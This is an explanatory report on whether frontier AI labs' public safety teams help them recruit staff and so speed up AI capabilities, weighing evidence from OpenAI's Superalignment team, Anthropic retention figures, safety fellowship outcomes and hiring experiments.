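# Do visible safety teams help AI labs recruit talent and so accelerate capabilities?

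## What is the argument that safety teams speed up AI?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. Many of their technical staff do capabilities work, which mainly makes AI models more powerful or brings more powerful ones sooner. The labs also have safety teams, whose stated job is to reduce serious harm from AI. These teams study alignment (how to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend) and interpretability (how to read what happens inside a model), and they test models for dangerous abilities.

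Some critics, most of whom fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, believe that a visible safety team brings that danger closer by helping a lab attract talent. They argue that a conscientious engineer who would never join a company that looked reckless may join one that looks careful. Her work then makes the company better at building AI, and its competitors hurry to keep up. The "recruiting effect" is the extra people a lab hires or keeps because of its public commitment to safety, and the critics claim that it is large enough to matter.

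### Four links

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. A public commitment to safety attracts people who would otherwise stay away.
2. Their work strengthens the lab's capabilities.
3. The lab could not easily have replaced them.
4. A stronger lab makes its rivals move faster.

All four depend on what would have happened otherwise, and they multiply, so the effect can shrink quickly. To use invented numbers, suppose a lab's reputation for safety attracts 100 researchers, 60 of whom end up doing capabilities work. The lab gains the work of 12 people if the next-best candidates would have done 80% as much, but only three if they would have done 95% as much.

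The claim that safety teams attract talent fails if people join labs for other reasons, such as money or status, because they would come anyway. Fortune (2024) reported pay packages as high as $10 million for experienced AI researchers and the lure of thousands of specialised chips, but also suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety might become increasingly important. In reply to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, one reader said that the main reason to work at a lab is money and status.

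Even a recruit who did come for safety may add nothing to capabilities. She may stay on safety work that has no use in products, or she may slow the lab down, for example by persuading her managers to delay a release. In that second case, recruiting her would have had the opposite effect to the one critics claim.

Replaceability, the degree to which the next-best candidate could have done the same work, is harder to estimate. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, many more people want to join lab safety teams than the labs have room for, and it is unclear how much worse the next hire would be. But a surplus of applicants for safety jobs is weak evidence about whether a lab could find another exceptional person to design its training runs.

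Replaceability also works differently for a group than for one person. A lab will find someone else if a single engineer turns down an offer, but if a whole community turns against the labs, each further refusal sends them lower down their lists of candidates. The writer Remmelt made roughly this point on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, under *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. He wanted effective altruism organisations (part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) to stop recommending lab jobs altogether, and said he would rather less talented people took them.

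If rival labs already move as fast as their money and chips allow, a few more good people at one lab will not speed them up. The critics' examples of labs provoking each other are OpenAI's scaling of its language models, which Remmelt says led Google and others to copy and compete, and the launch of ChatGPT. These examples involve techniques and products, and neither shows the effect of a marginal hire. If the lab that gains staff is behind the leaders and the leaders do not react, the most dangerous systems will arrive no earlier.

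### Two versions of the argument

People often run together two different stories about how safety leads to capabilities.

One version of the argument is that safety researchers themselves get drawn into capabilities work. A lab might hire someone to study alignment, then move her onto a product when its deadline approaches. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, warned that employees can be told to do research they never signed up for, and must then comply or lose their jobs. He also passed on a second-hand report that Google managers were making DeepMind safety researchers spend some of their time on Gemini, the company's main model, but said he could not confirm it.

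In the other version of the argument, safety researchers do no capabilities work themselves, but their presence reassures other people, who join to do that work with a clear conscience. Mikhail Samin stated this most plainly in a post addressed to Anthropic's employees. He wrote that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic because they think it is good for the world that Anthropic should be at the frontier, and that they would not do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He compared this with OpenAI's earlier hiring, when its nonprofit structure attracted talent. Samin gave no source for "dozens", so the number is best read as the impression of someone close to insiders.

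Testing these two explanations would take different evidence. To test whether labs draw safety researchers into capabilities work, one would follow safety hires and see what they work on a few years later. To test whether safety teams reassure capabilities staff, one would ask those staff why they joined and where they would otherwise have gone. If the harm comes from reassigned researchers, it grows with the size of the safety team, but reassurance might need only a small team with good publicity.

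A safety researcher who fears being reassigned to capabilities work has a reason to refuse the job, or at least to ask hard questions before accepting it. One who fears improving the lab's reputation has a weaker reason to refuse, since the team will exist and appear in the recruiting material whether or not she joins.

### Moving people around, and bringing them in

A safety team that helps one lab recruit does not necessarily speed up the field, because the recruits may come from other frontier labs. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, went to Anthropic to do what Fortune called "basically the same job". His case shows that a reputation for safety may help one lab hire from another, but his move did not add to the total number of people working at frontier labs. If he had been a capabilities researcher, the move would have sped up Anthropic and slowed down OpenAI,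 at least until OpenAI filled the vacancy.

A researcher adds to the total if they come from a university or a nonprofit, or would have refused to work at any other frontier lab. If 70 of the 100 researchers in the invented example came from other frontier labs, the field gained 30 people at first, plus any outsiders those labs then hired as replacements. The dozens of people Samin describes would count as additions, because by his account they would not have done this work elsewhere.

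Transfers between labs can still affect the race. When people leave the leading lab for a struggling newcomer, their move may slow the leader or turn a two-way contest into a three-way one.

### Who makes the argument, and in what form

In a February 2024 post, Remmelt gave four reasons against doing technical safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The last was that looking serious about safety helps labs attract "idealistic capability researchers", lobby politicians and sell to consumers. He had raised the same worry nine months earlier in an email to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and lists jobs at the labs.

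William the Kiwi, a commenter on Remmelt's post, suggested that a safety team lets otherwise cautious people tell themselves the company is at least doing something, so they take jobs they would reconsider if they had all the information. Better information might keep these recruits away, whereas the recruits Samin describes believe that a careful lab at the frontier makes the world safer, and someone would have to persuade them that it doesn't.

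The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt raised the most probing objections. Remmelt agreed with his summary of Remmelt's view, that a safety team improves a lab's perceived safety much more than its actual safety. Cotton-Barratt said that this view, taken seriously, would mean the world would be better off if labs invested less in safety. He could not rule that out, but found it "galaxy-brained", too clever to trust without robust arguments. He also doubted that outsiders such as investors and regulators can tell a good safety team from a mediocre one. Prospective recruits probably can, to some extent, so this doubt applies less to recruiting than to the rest of Remmelt's case.

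Oliver Habryka's criticism comes from inside the community that supplied many of these recruits. He helped run Lightcone, which provided a shared office in Berkeley for people working on catastrophic risks. In January 2023 he wrote messages to the office's users explaining why it was closing, and these were published later that year in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. As he understood it, Anthropic planned to do a lot of capabilities research, so that it would have a say once AI became really dangerous, and then behave more carefully than everyone else. He did not think this plan was doomed in itself, but he thought it depended on trust in Anthropic's leaders. Without that trust, in his view, the company was merely "adding another player to an AI arms race".

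Remmelt quoted that passage in his email, but it criticises a lab's strategy and does not directly address who joins because of a safety team. Habryka came closer to the recruiting claim in a message from October 2022, which *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* also reproduces. He argued that researchers gain by branding the same work as both alignment and capabilities, because the alignment label brings credibility with effective altruists, who have "a surprisingly strong talent pool". He also believed that people worried about AI risk had produced a very substantial share of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), though he offered no count. He allowed that the same circles may simply select for intelligence and a taste for strange ideas, but thought this somewhat less likely. If that is the explanation, many of these people might have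 gone into AI without any talk of safety.

In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025), Joe Rogero tells software engineers who asked him whether to join such a lab that his answer is always no. The post appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long pessimistic about making advanced AI safe. Rogero mainly fears that institutional pressure will bend recruits' judgement and research. He also argues that most of the labs' safety work either enables further scaling or provides an excuse for it, which touches on the idea that safety work reassures people.

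Rogero also considers the engineer who reasons that somebody else would take the job anyway. He concedes that this engineer may well be no better than the alternative hire, but adds that he would not want humanity's future to depend on the engineer being bad enough at the job. The concession weakens his claim that signing up to assist frontier capabilities research is one of the gravest mistakes a person can make, because if the next engineer would have done the same work, joining changes much less than that claim implies.

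### Safetywashing

Much of this debate uses the word safetywashing, which means making a company or project look safer than it is by associating it with safety work. Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing. His opening example was a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron. According to the account he relied on, Chevron spent little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them. Scholl allowed that motives can be mixed. He thought that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good, and that some of the people who put them up surely mean it.

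LessWrong users later argued over whether the word "safetywashing" implies intent, after a critic judged two papers from an Anthropic safety fellowship to be mainly capabilities research. One defender said that safetywashing requires intent by definition, so "accidental safetywashing" makes as little sense as accidental first-degree murder. Another, who knew the researchers, took the word as an attack on their motives and thought it simpler to assume that people one disagrees with are mistaken. Their opponents replied that greenwashing seldom involves conscious scheming either. They argued that people rationalise when billions of dollars are at stake, and that the word fits whenever a company's incentives explain the work better than a straightforward concern about risk does.

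A lab's intentions matter for blame but much less for recruiting, because applicants respond to what they see. The recruiting argument applies even without safetywashing, since a sincere and competent safety team should reassure a conscientious engineer at least as well as one that exists for show. A lab therefore cannot escape the criticism merely by doing its safety work properly.

Two related claims are often made alongside the recruitment argument. The first is that safety techniques make products better. Habryka guesses that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, removed an obstacle to selling AI and so attracted a great deal of investment. The second is that a safety image wins over regulators, who then demand less. Either claim could be true even if no engineer ever chose an employer because of safety.

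### How defenders reply

Some defenders say that the effect is small. A reply to Samin described Anthropic as a middleman and argued that if it had never existed, investors would still pay for AI research and researchers would still do it for money at other companies. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued similarly that if one person refuses a job, someone slightly less skilled, and less motivated by safety, will take it.

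Others accept that there is a downside but think the benefits outweigh it. Derek Shiller, answering Remmelt, guessed that capabilities researchers would take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried about them. He added that employees can blow the whistle on reckless behaviour, which outsiders cannot. Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was joining a lab to work on its model's character. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, calls such a job an important option whose impact is "hard to assess".

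The boldest reply is that strengthening a careful lab is good in itself. Such a lab might handle powerful AI more responsibly, argue for sensible regulation, or push rivals towards better practice, an aim Anthropic calls a "race to the top". This reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that the effect is small, since recruits who barely strengthen a lab cannot do much to put a careful lab ahead. It also works only for some employers because, as *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out, it cannot be true of every lab at once.

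## Does a public commitment to safety bring labs people they would not otherwise get?

A lab could test this cleanly by advertising one research job to two random groups, mentioning its safety work to only one of them, and comparing who applied. Economists have run similar experiments with other kinds of employer. The evidence on AI labs is much less clear, and most of it concerns OpenAI, which made a large public promise about safety and did not keep it, and Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful of the two.

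### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. It also advertised jobs, telling people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!"

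Taken at face value, this invitation asks machine learning experts to move into safety, which is the reverse of what the critics fear. An engineer who left a product team at Google to answer it would have given up capabilities work. The critics' argument applies instead to people who read the announcement, felt reassured about OpenAI and joined to do work other than safety. Some people probably did, but nobody knows how many.

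Even the team itself was drawn mainly from people already at OpenAI. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), Leike said that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined it, and others came from elsewhere in the company.

Leike later told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". The blogger thezvi quotes their April 2026 investigation at length in *OpenAI #16*. This is about as direct as testimony on the recruiting effect gets, since Leike ran the team and saw who stayed. But he was talking about keeping people rather than recruiting them, and he was best placed to observe safety researchers. His remark leaves open whether the promise also kept engineers who trained OpenAI's models.

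OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had promised. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that the team's allocation never came close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

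Those percentages are not quite comparable. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether that meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI's total had since doubled, 5% of the old total would be only 2.5% of the new one, and the shortfall would look much smaller. Few readers of the announcement probably understood it that way, though. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

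Worryingly, the 20% promise could attract candidates long before anyone could check it, and it required little of the lab while people believed it. This gives some support to Remmelt's view that safety teams improve a lab's perceived safety more than its actual safety, at least for a year or so.

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI disbanded their team and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months.

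By August the losses were larger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, estimated that the company still had about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought people were "sort of individually giving up" rather than acting together. He added that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

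Leike joined Anthropic within the month, saying that he would "continue the superalignment mission" there. In the Fortune article *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, which suggested that safety was becoming a draw, Lazzaro (2024) argued from Leike's move and the other resignations that engineers might also avoid companies they thought reckless, for fear of being blamed for harmful AI.

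Leike's move does not show how often a lab's commitment to safety attracts engineers who train new models. A safety researcher has practical reasons to care about that commitment, because it determines how many chips he gets and whether anyone uses his results. An engineer who trains new models can expect plenty of chips at any frontier lab, so if she cares about the lab's commitment to safety, it would have to be for reasons of conscience alone.

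OpenAI, meanwhile, kept hiring. Its research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, and in 2025 it hired 5.7 researchers and engineers for each one who left, according to Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). In June 2026 OpenAI recruited Noam Shazeer, who had been co-leading Google's Gemini.

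OpenAI might have grown even faster with its reputation intact. It also still had safety staff, so an applicant in 2025 who wanted reassurance could find some. An OpenAI employee who works on alignment and posts as roon says that the alignment team is one of the company's "largest and most compute rich research programs". Even so, OpenAI lost nearly half of its long-term safety researchers, publicly and with recriminations, and had little visible trouble attracting other people. That is evidence against the view that labs depend on a good reputation for safety to recruit.

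OpenAI's early years fit the critics' argument better. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, assured early hires that it would stay a nonprofit, and programmers accepted much lower pay to join, according to thezvi's account of the New Yorker investigation. The founders had also vowed not to put speed ahead of safety. This is better evidence than most because the programmers acted on a preference instead of only stating one. It supports Samin's claim that OpenAI's structure once attracted talent. But recruits were also choosing a nonprofit employer and colleagues such as Sutskever, so nobody can say how many would have accepted the same pay cut without the promises about safety.

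An episode in the same account suggests that managers took employees' moral objections seriously. OpenAI executives discussed getting several governments to bid against each other for its technology, but dropped the plan after employees talked about quitting. (Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says he was not serious about it.) A former employee who had opposed the plan said that Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

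### Anthropic's staff figures

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. If a reputation for safety helps any lab recruit, it should help Anthropic.

The usual evidence is a report by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

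People often repeat these numbers without saying whom they cover. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described the 80% as retention among employees hired over the last two years, but two-year retention cannot be measured for people hired less than two years ago. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic was a small, new company then, and its early recruits may have little in common with the thousands of people who have applied since.

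The lead over DeepMind is also very small. If Anthropic had hired 300 people in that period, six more departures would have erased that lead. The data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves and do not always update. The Meta figure covers the whole company because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. DeepMind also reportedly held some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months, which would keep people there regardless of what they thought of its safety work.

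The flows between labs look more impressive, but SignalFire does not appear to have adjusted them for the labs' sizes. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, eight moves to Anthropic for every one in return would mean that an OpenAI engineer was only twice as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. SignalFire itself says that some of the imbalance is to be expected when a fashionable start-up hires from a larger and older team.

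Three months later, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left the newer AI labs out of its long-term retention comparison because they had not existed long enough. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) pointed out the same problem. SignalFire's next annual report (2026) gives no retention figures for individual labs.

Zeki's 2026 data cover a more relevant group. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and sales staff. The table shows Zeki's figures beside SignalFire's two-year retention rates from 2025.

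| Lab | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Hires per leaver, 2025 (Zeki) | Yearly growth in technical staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | no figure |

Anthropic's ratio of 22 hires per leaver partly reflects how fast it is growing. If Anthropic and OpenAI each grew at their average rates in 2025, the number of leavers would equal about 7% of Anthropic's technical staff at the start of the year and about 21% of OpenAI's. Accounting for growth this way narrows the gap between the two companies from nearly fourfold to roughly threefold, which is still large.

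The raw ratio may not be reliable either. SignalFire's August 2025 report estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each hired two to three engineers for every one they lost. Zeki's figure for Meta is similar, but its figure for Anthropic is 22. The two firms count different jobs over different periods, which may explain some of the gap, but a ratio that varies this much between datasets is weak evidence.

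If Anthropic does attract and keep people unusually well, the reason could be safety, but it could also be rising share prices, a popular product, good colleagues or the appeal of working for a company that seems to be winning. Meta, which was recruiting with very large cash offers, drew almost as many people from DeepMind as Anthropic did, which hints that money matters too. According to Zeki, 25% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

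Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan why colleagues were leaving. They mentioned cash from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". That is a principled complaint, but it is about scientific freedom. None of the reasons was safety, and frustration at falling behind in a race is close to the opposite of the motive the critics describe.

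SignalFire's original report attributes Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible working, career paths that don't force people into management, and engineers liking its model, Claude. It does not credit safety, but Nolan added in her Fortune coverage of the report that Anthropic's commitment to safety "appears to have also attracted some top engineers", and gave Leike as her example.

In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), Nick Lewis, who leads recruiting for Anthropic's sales and marketing side, said that the company interviews every candidate about its values and will turn away excellent people who do not share its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, the retention figures partly reflect whom Anthropic chooses, since people who pass such an interview are more likely to stay. Anthropic would also lose some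 capable engineers this way, and any estimate of the recruiting effect should subtract them. Candidates who know about the interview have good reason to talk about safety whether or not it influenced them.

The same article reports that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accept, compared with 95% of those offered sales and marketing jobs. Researchers probably accept less often because they have more rival offers. If concern about AI risk were driving these decisions, one might expect researchers, who tend to know more about it, to accept at least as often as salespeople. Concern about safety may still have persuaded some of the 88%, but one cannot tell from the acceptance rate.

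People turning down higher pay would be more convincing evidence. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at Anthropic and other labs. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not match the offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He added that employees were staying anyway.

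Some of those employees may well have stayed out of conviction, but they also held, or could expect, shares in Anthropic. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A researcher who refused Meta's money in 2025 may therefore have made the better-paid choice, and may have expected to. Early OpenAI staff who took a pay cut to join a nonprofit had no such prospect, so their decisions are stronger evidence of conviction.

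First-hand accounts provide only a little evidence. Leike said what work he wanted to continue at Anthropic, and Joe Carlsmith has explained at length why he joined, but both went there to work on making models safe. Amodei has said that interpretability research attracts recruits, but he again did not distinguish people who came to do that research from people who were only reassured by it. For capabilities staff, Samin's unsourced "dozens" is still the closest thing to a count.

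Whatever the effect was in Anthropic's early years, it is probably weaker now. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Amodei warned his staff that more and more people were coming for the money rather than the mission. The report is second-hand, but the trend would be unsurprising. A small company with uncertain prospects mostly attracts people who believe in it. Once its shares look very valuable, many others want to join, and believers make up a smaller proportion of applicants.

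### Experiments with other employers

The labs' own figures don't separate safety from the other reasons people join. Randomised experiments are useful here, even from very different workplaces, because they keep the job the same and change only what applicants hear about the employer.

For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano ran experiments on Elance and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites where people find short online jobs. She told some workers, chosen at random, about the employer's social responsibility. On both sites, these workers asked for less money for the same job than workers who weren't told. This is similar to the early OpenAI pattern, in that people gave up some pay to work for an employer they thought well of.

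Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List created a company for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019). They advertised real jobs, varied the wage and whether the advertisement presented the work as socially oriented, and then hired people and measured their output. Among more than 1,100 job seekers, the social message raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work.

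That last result affects how replaceable these recruits are. A lab could easily find substitutes for average workers, but if a good reputation attracts better ones, the next-best candidates are poorer replacements and the critics' argument is stronger.

Both experiments make the first link in that argument plausible, but their numbers do not apply to AI labs. The wage comparison would imply that a social message is worth $360,000 a year to a researcher earning $1 million, which is not credible because it extrapolates from routine work at ordinary wages. A 25% rise in applications also would not mean 25% more staff. A lab with 100 vacancies and 2,000 qualified applicants would not hire more people if another 500 applied, though it may hire slightly better ones.

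Applicants for these jobs also knew almost nothing about the employer beyond what the experimenters told them, so a short message could change their whole impression. AI researchers have friends at the labs, read their papers and follow their public disputes, so an announcement impresses them less and they notice sooner when a company breaks its word. They also rarely choose between a lab that talks about safety and one that never mentions it. Instead they compare the labs' commitments, which may differ only slightly.

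The effect may be larger in AI than in the experiments, which offered workers an employer that did some good in the world. A researcher who takes the catastrophic risks seriously is deciding whether to help build something she thinks could kill a great many people, and she may refuse any salary from a company she considers reckless. She is also likely to be well paid wherever she goes, which makes it easier to act on her conscience. Neither experiment included capabilities researchers, so we can't tell from them how many think like this.

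## Do people who join for safety end up advancing capabilities?

A recruit who joins because of a lab's reputation for safety speeds up AI only if she does capabilities work that nobody else would have done equally well. The labs say little about what their safety-minded recruits do later. The closest available data come from programmes that train people for careers in AI safety. Some of these programmes lead straight to jobs at the labs.

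### Where the training programmes lead

MATS is a 12-week fellowship that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, including some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that 446 fellows had taken part so far and that about 80% of alumni now worked directly in AI safety or security. An earlier advertisement gave the same share for people who finished before 2025, and said that they included more than 200 at the three labs, the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several other organisations. That total includes government and nonprofit employers, so it doesn't show how many alumni worked at the labs. Neither advertisement gives a figure for capabilities jobs.

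MATS seems to know that its data are limited. In September 2026 it advertised for someone to build a reliable record of what fellows go on to do, and MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026) described the organisation's view of its impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". Its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, and an analysis for MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were overrepresented among them.

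The fullest public breakdown covers much earlier fellows. In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023). The 72 who responded, 46% of those surveyed, classified their own work. Of these, 49% said they had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it has bad aims), 29% said they were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% said they worked on capabilities.

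That 1.4% is one person, and a correction to the report adds two more who answered too late to be included in the statistics. One of the three was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which doesn't sound like capabilities work. The other two were working on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model acquires much of its ability by learning from enormous amounts of text. One of them also worked on alignment. Two people are too few to establish a rate, but they did what the critics fear when they trained for safety, joined the lab best known for it, and helped to build its models.

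About 85 alumni did not answer. If one in ten of them had gone into capabilities, the true share would have been about 6%.

In 2026, someone writing for MATS said that its career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The comment was on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS. If 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS advertises, that ratio would put about 10% in capabilities work, or roughly 45 of the 446 fellows, although the two figures may not cover the same people. An outside analyst made a quick count of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, using AI tools and subjective judgement, and put about 4.5% at frontier labs in jobs outside the safety teams. A fair guess seems to be that between a few per cent and a tenth of fellows go into capabilities work.

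Anthropic's Fellows Program is a more direct route into a lab. It launched in 2024 as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on safety research. Anthropic says that more than 35% of past fellows then joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, and that it supported many others to do such work elsewhere. Anthropic also says on a job page that over 40% received a full-time offer. Non-response is less of a worry here because the company knows whom it hired. But Anthropic decided what counted as safety work, and the 35% figure covers only the jobs fellows took when they joined. They may have different jobs two years later.

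The programme has also widened. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* gives its purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent". For the cohort starting in January 2027, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks in reinforcement learning and "ML Systems & Performance" alongside those in safety and security. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and labs use it heavily to make models more capable. Performance work makes models cheaper to train and run. Fellows may use both for safety research, but capabilities teams want the same skills. The programme still asks applicants for an interest in reducing catastrophic risks.

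### The organisers' reply

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, listed the criticism that safety training programmes encourage "talent that ends up furthering capabilities". He accepted that this was a real and important concern. He replied, among other things, that safety is the more neglected field, so an extra safety researcher should add more than an extra capabilities researcher.

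A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher then falls from ten to seven.

This is reassuring only if the danger depends on the balance between the two kinds of work. If it depends more on how soon powerful AI arrives, the extra 500 capabilities researchers still bring it closer. Another commenter worried that safety work which makes models just reliable enough to release may let companies release more powerful ones. The person writing for MATS thought that one new safety researcher probably outweighs about 100 new capabilities researchers, and that a figure of ten "isn't crazy", but gave no calculation for either number. With eight safety hires for every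 capabilities hire, MATS does net harm only if a typical capabilities hire does more harm than eight typical safety hires do good. Few people would believe that unless they think most of the labs' safety work is useless or worse.

MATS's effect on capabilities also depends on what alumni would have done otherwise. One former fellow told MATS that without the programme they would probably not have gone into technical research, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Another had given up a job as a machine learning engineer, so in that case MATS may have reduced the amount of capabilities work.

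Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, recalls in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he expected to go into finance and nearly accepted an offer from Jane Street, a trading firm. After a year of AI safety internships, he joined Anthropic, where he began working on interpretability. The grantmaker admits to picking such stories, but they show that people who care about safety can be real additions to the labs. However, Nanda added to their safety research, and the critics' argument requires people like him to end up working on capabilities.

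### Drift inside the labs

80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks try out for other roles. It mentions this only in passing, without naming the companies or saying how many applicants agreed. The recruiters may have thought that these candidates suited other teams. Still, advertising safety jobs could bring in capabilities staff this way without anyone planning it.

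People who join for safety can also become less concerned about risk over time. Two of the specialists who contributed to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of views on whether people worried about AI should take capabilities jobs, warned that colleagues and comfortable promotions can have this effect. Neither offered numbers. The share of safety hires still doing safety work after a few years would settle the matter, but only the labs could easily supply that figure.

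A lab can favour safety research that also improves its products, so job titles alone would not settle whether people who join for safety end up advancing capabilities. One commenter on LessWrong claimed that most labs' safety teams exist mainly to reduce public fear and to stop models disobeying in ways that make them less useful. Someone replied that this was "very false" of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and "fairly false" of OpenAI. The same person added that a lot depends on how good a team is at finding useful work that an indifferent employer won't resist. Some of that work, such as stopping a model from helping bioterrorists, is easy to justify commercially.

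The first commenter then cited Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that OpenAI heavily favours safety work that also increases capabilities. If so, a researcher could stay on a safety team there for years and spend much of her time making the company's models more useful. The commenter conceded that DeepMind and Anthropic might be somewhat better, but still thought their interpretability papers gave ideas to people building more powerful models.

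Another participant doubted that this happens much. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, came from trying to make the best use of computer hardware, and other important advances came from correcting mistakes in earlier methods or from old mathematical intuitions. None of these advances required a detailed understanding of what goes on inside a network. The participant argued that it is hard to advance a field by accident when a hundred brilliant and well-funded people are trying to do it on purpose. That seems right for interpretability so far, but it is less convincing for training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which went from alignment research into commercial chatbots.

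### How replaceable is a researcher?

One of the anonymous specialists tried to estimate how much difference a single recruit would make by ending up in capabilities. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the field by 1/6,000. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers and powerful AI were ten years away, that person would bring it forward by about 15 hours.

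The estimate is crude. Many conference authors do work with little bearing on the most capable models, so the relevant group may have been much smaller, and the field has changed a lot since 2021. The specialist also said the argument does not apply to large actors such as major labs. This matters here because the recruiting effect concerns everyone a lab attracts, and a hundred recruits at 1/6,000 each would add 1.7%.

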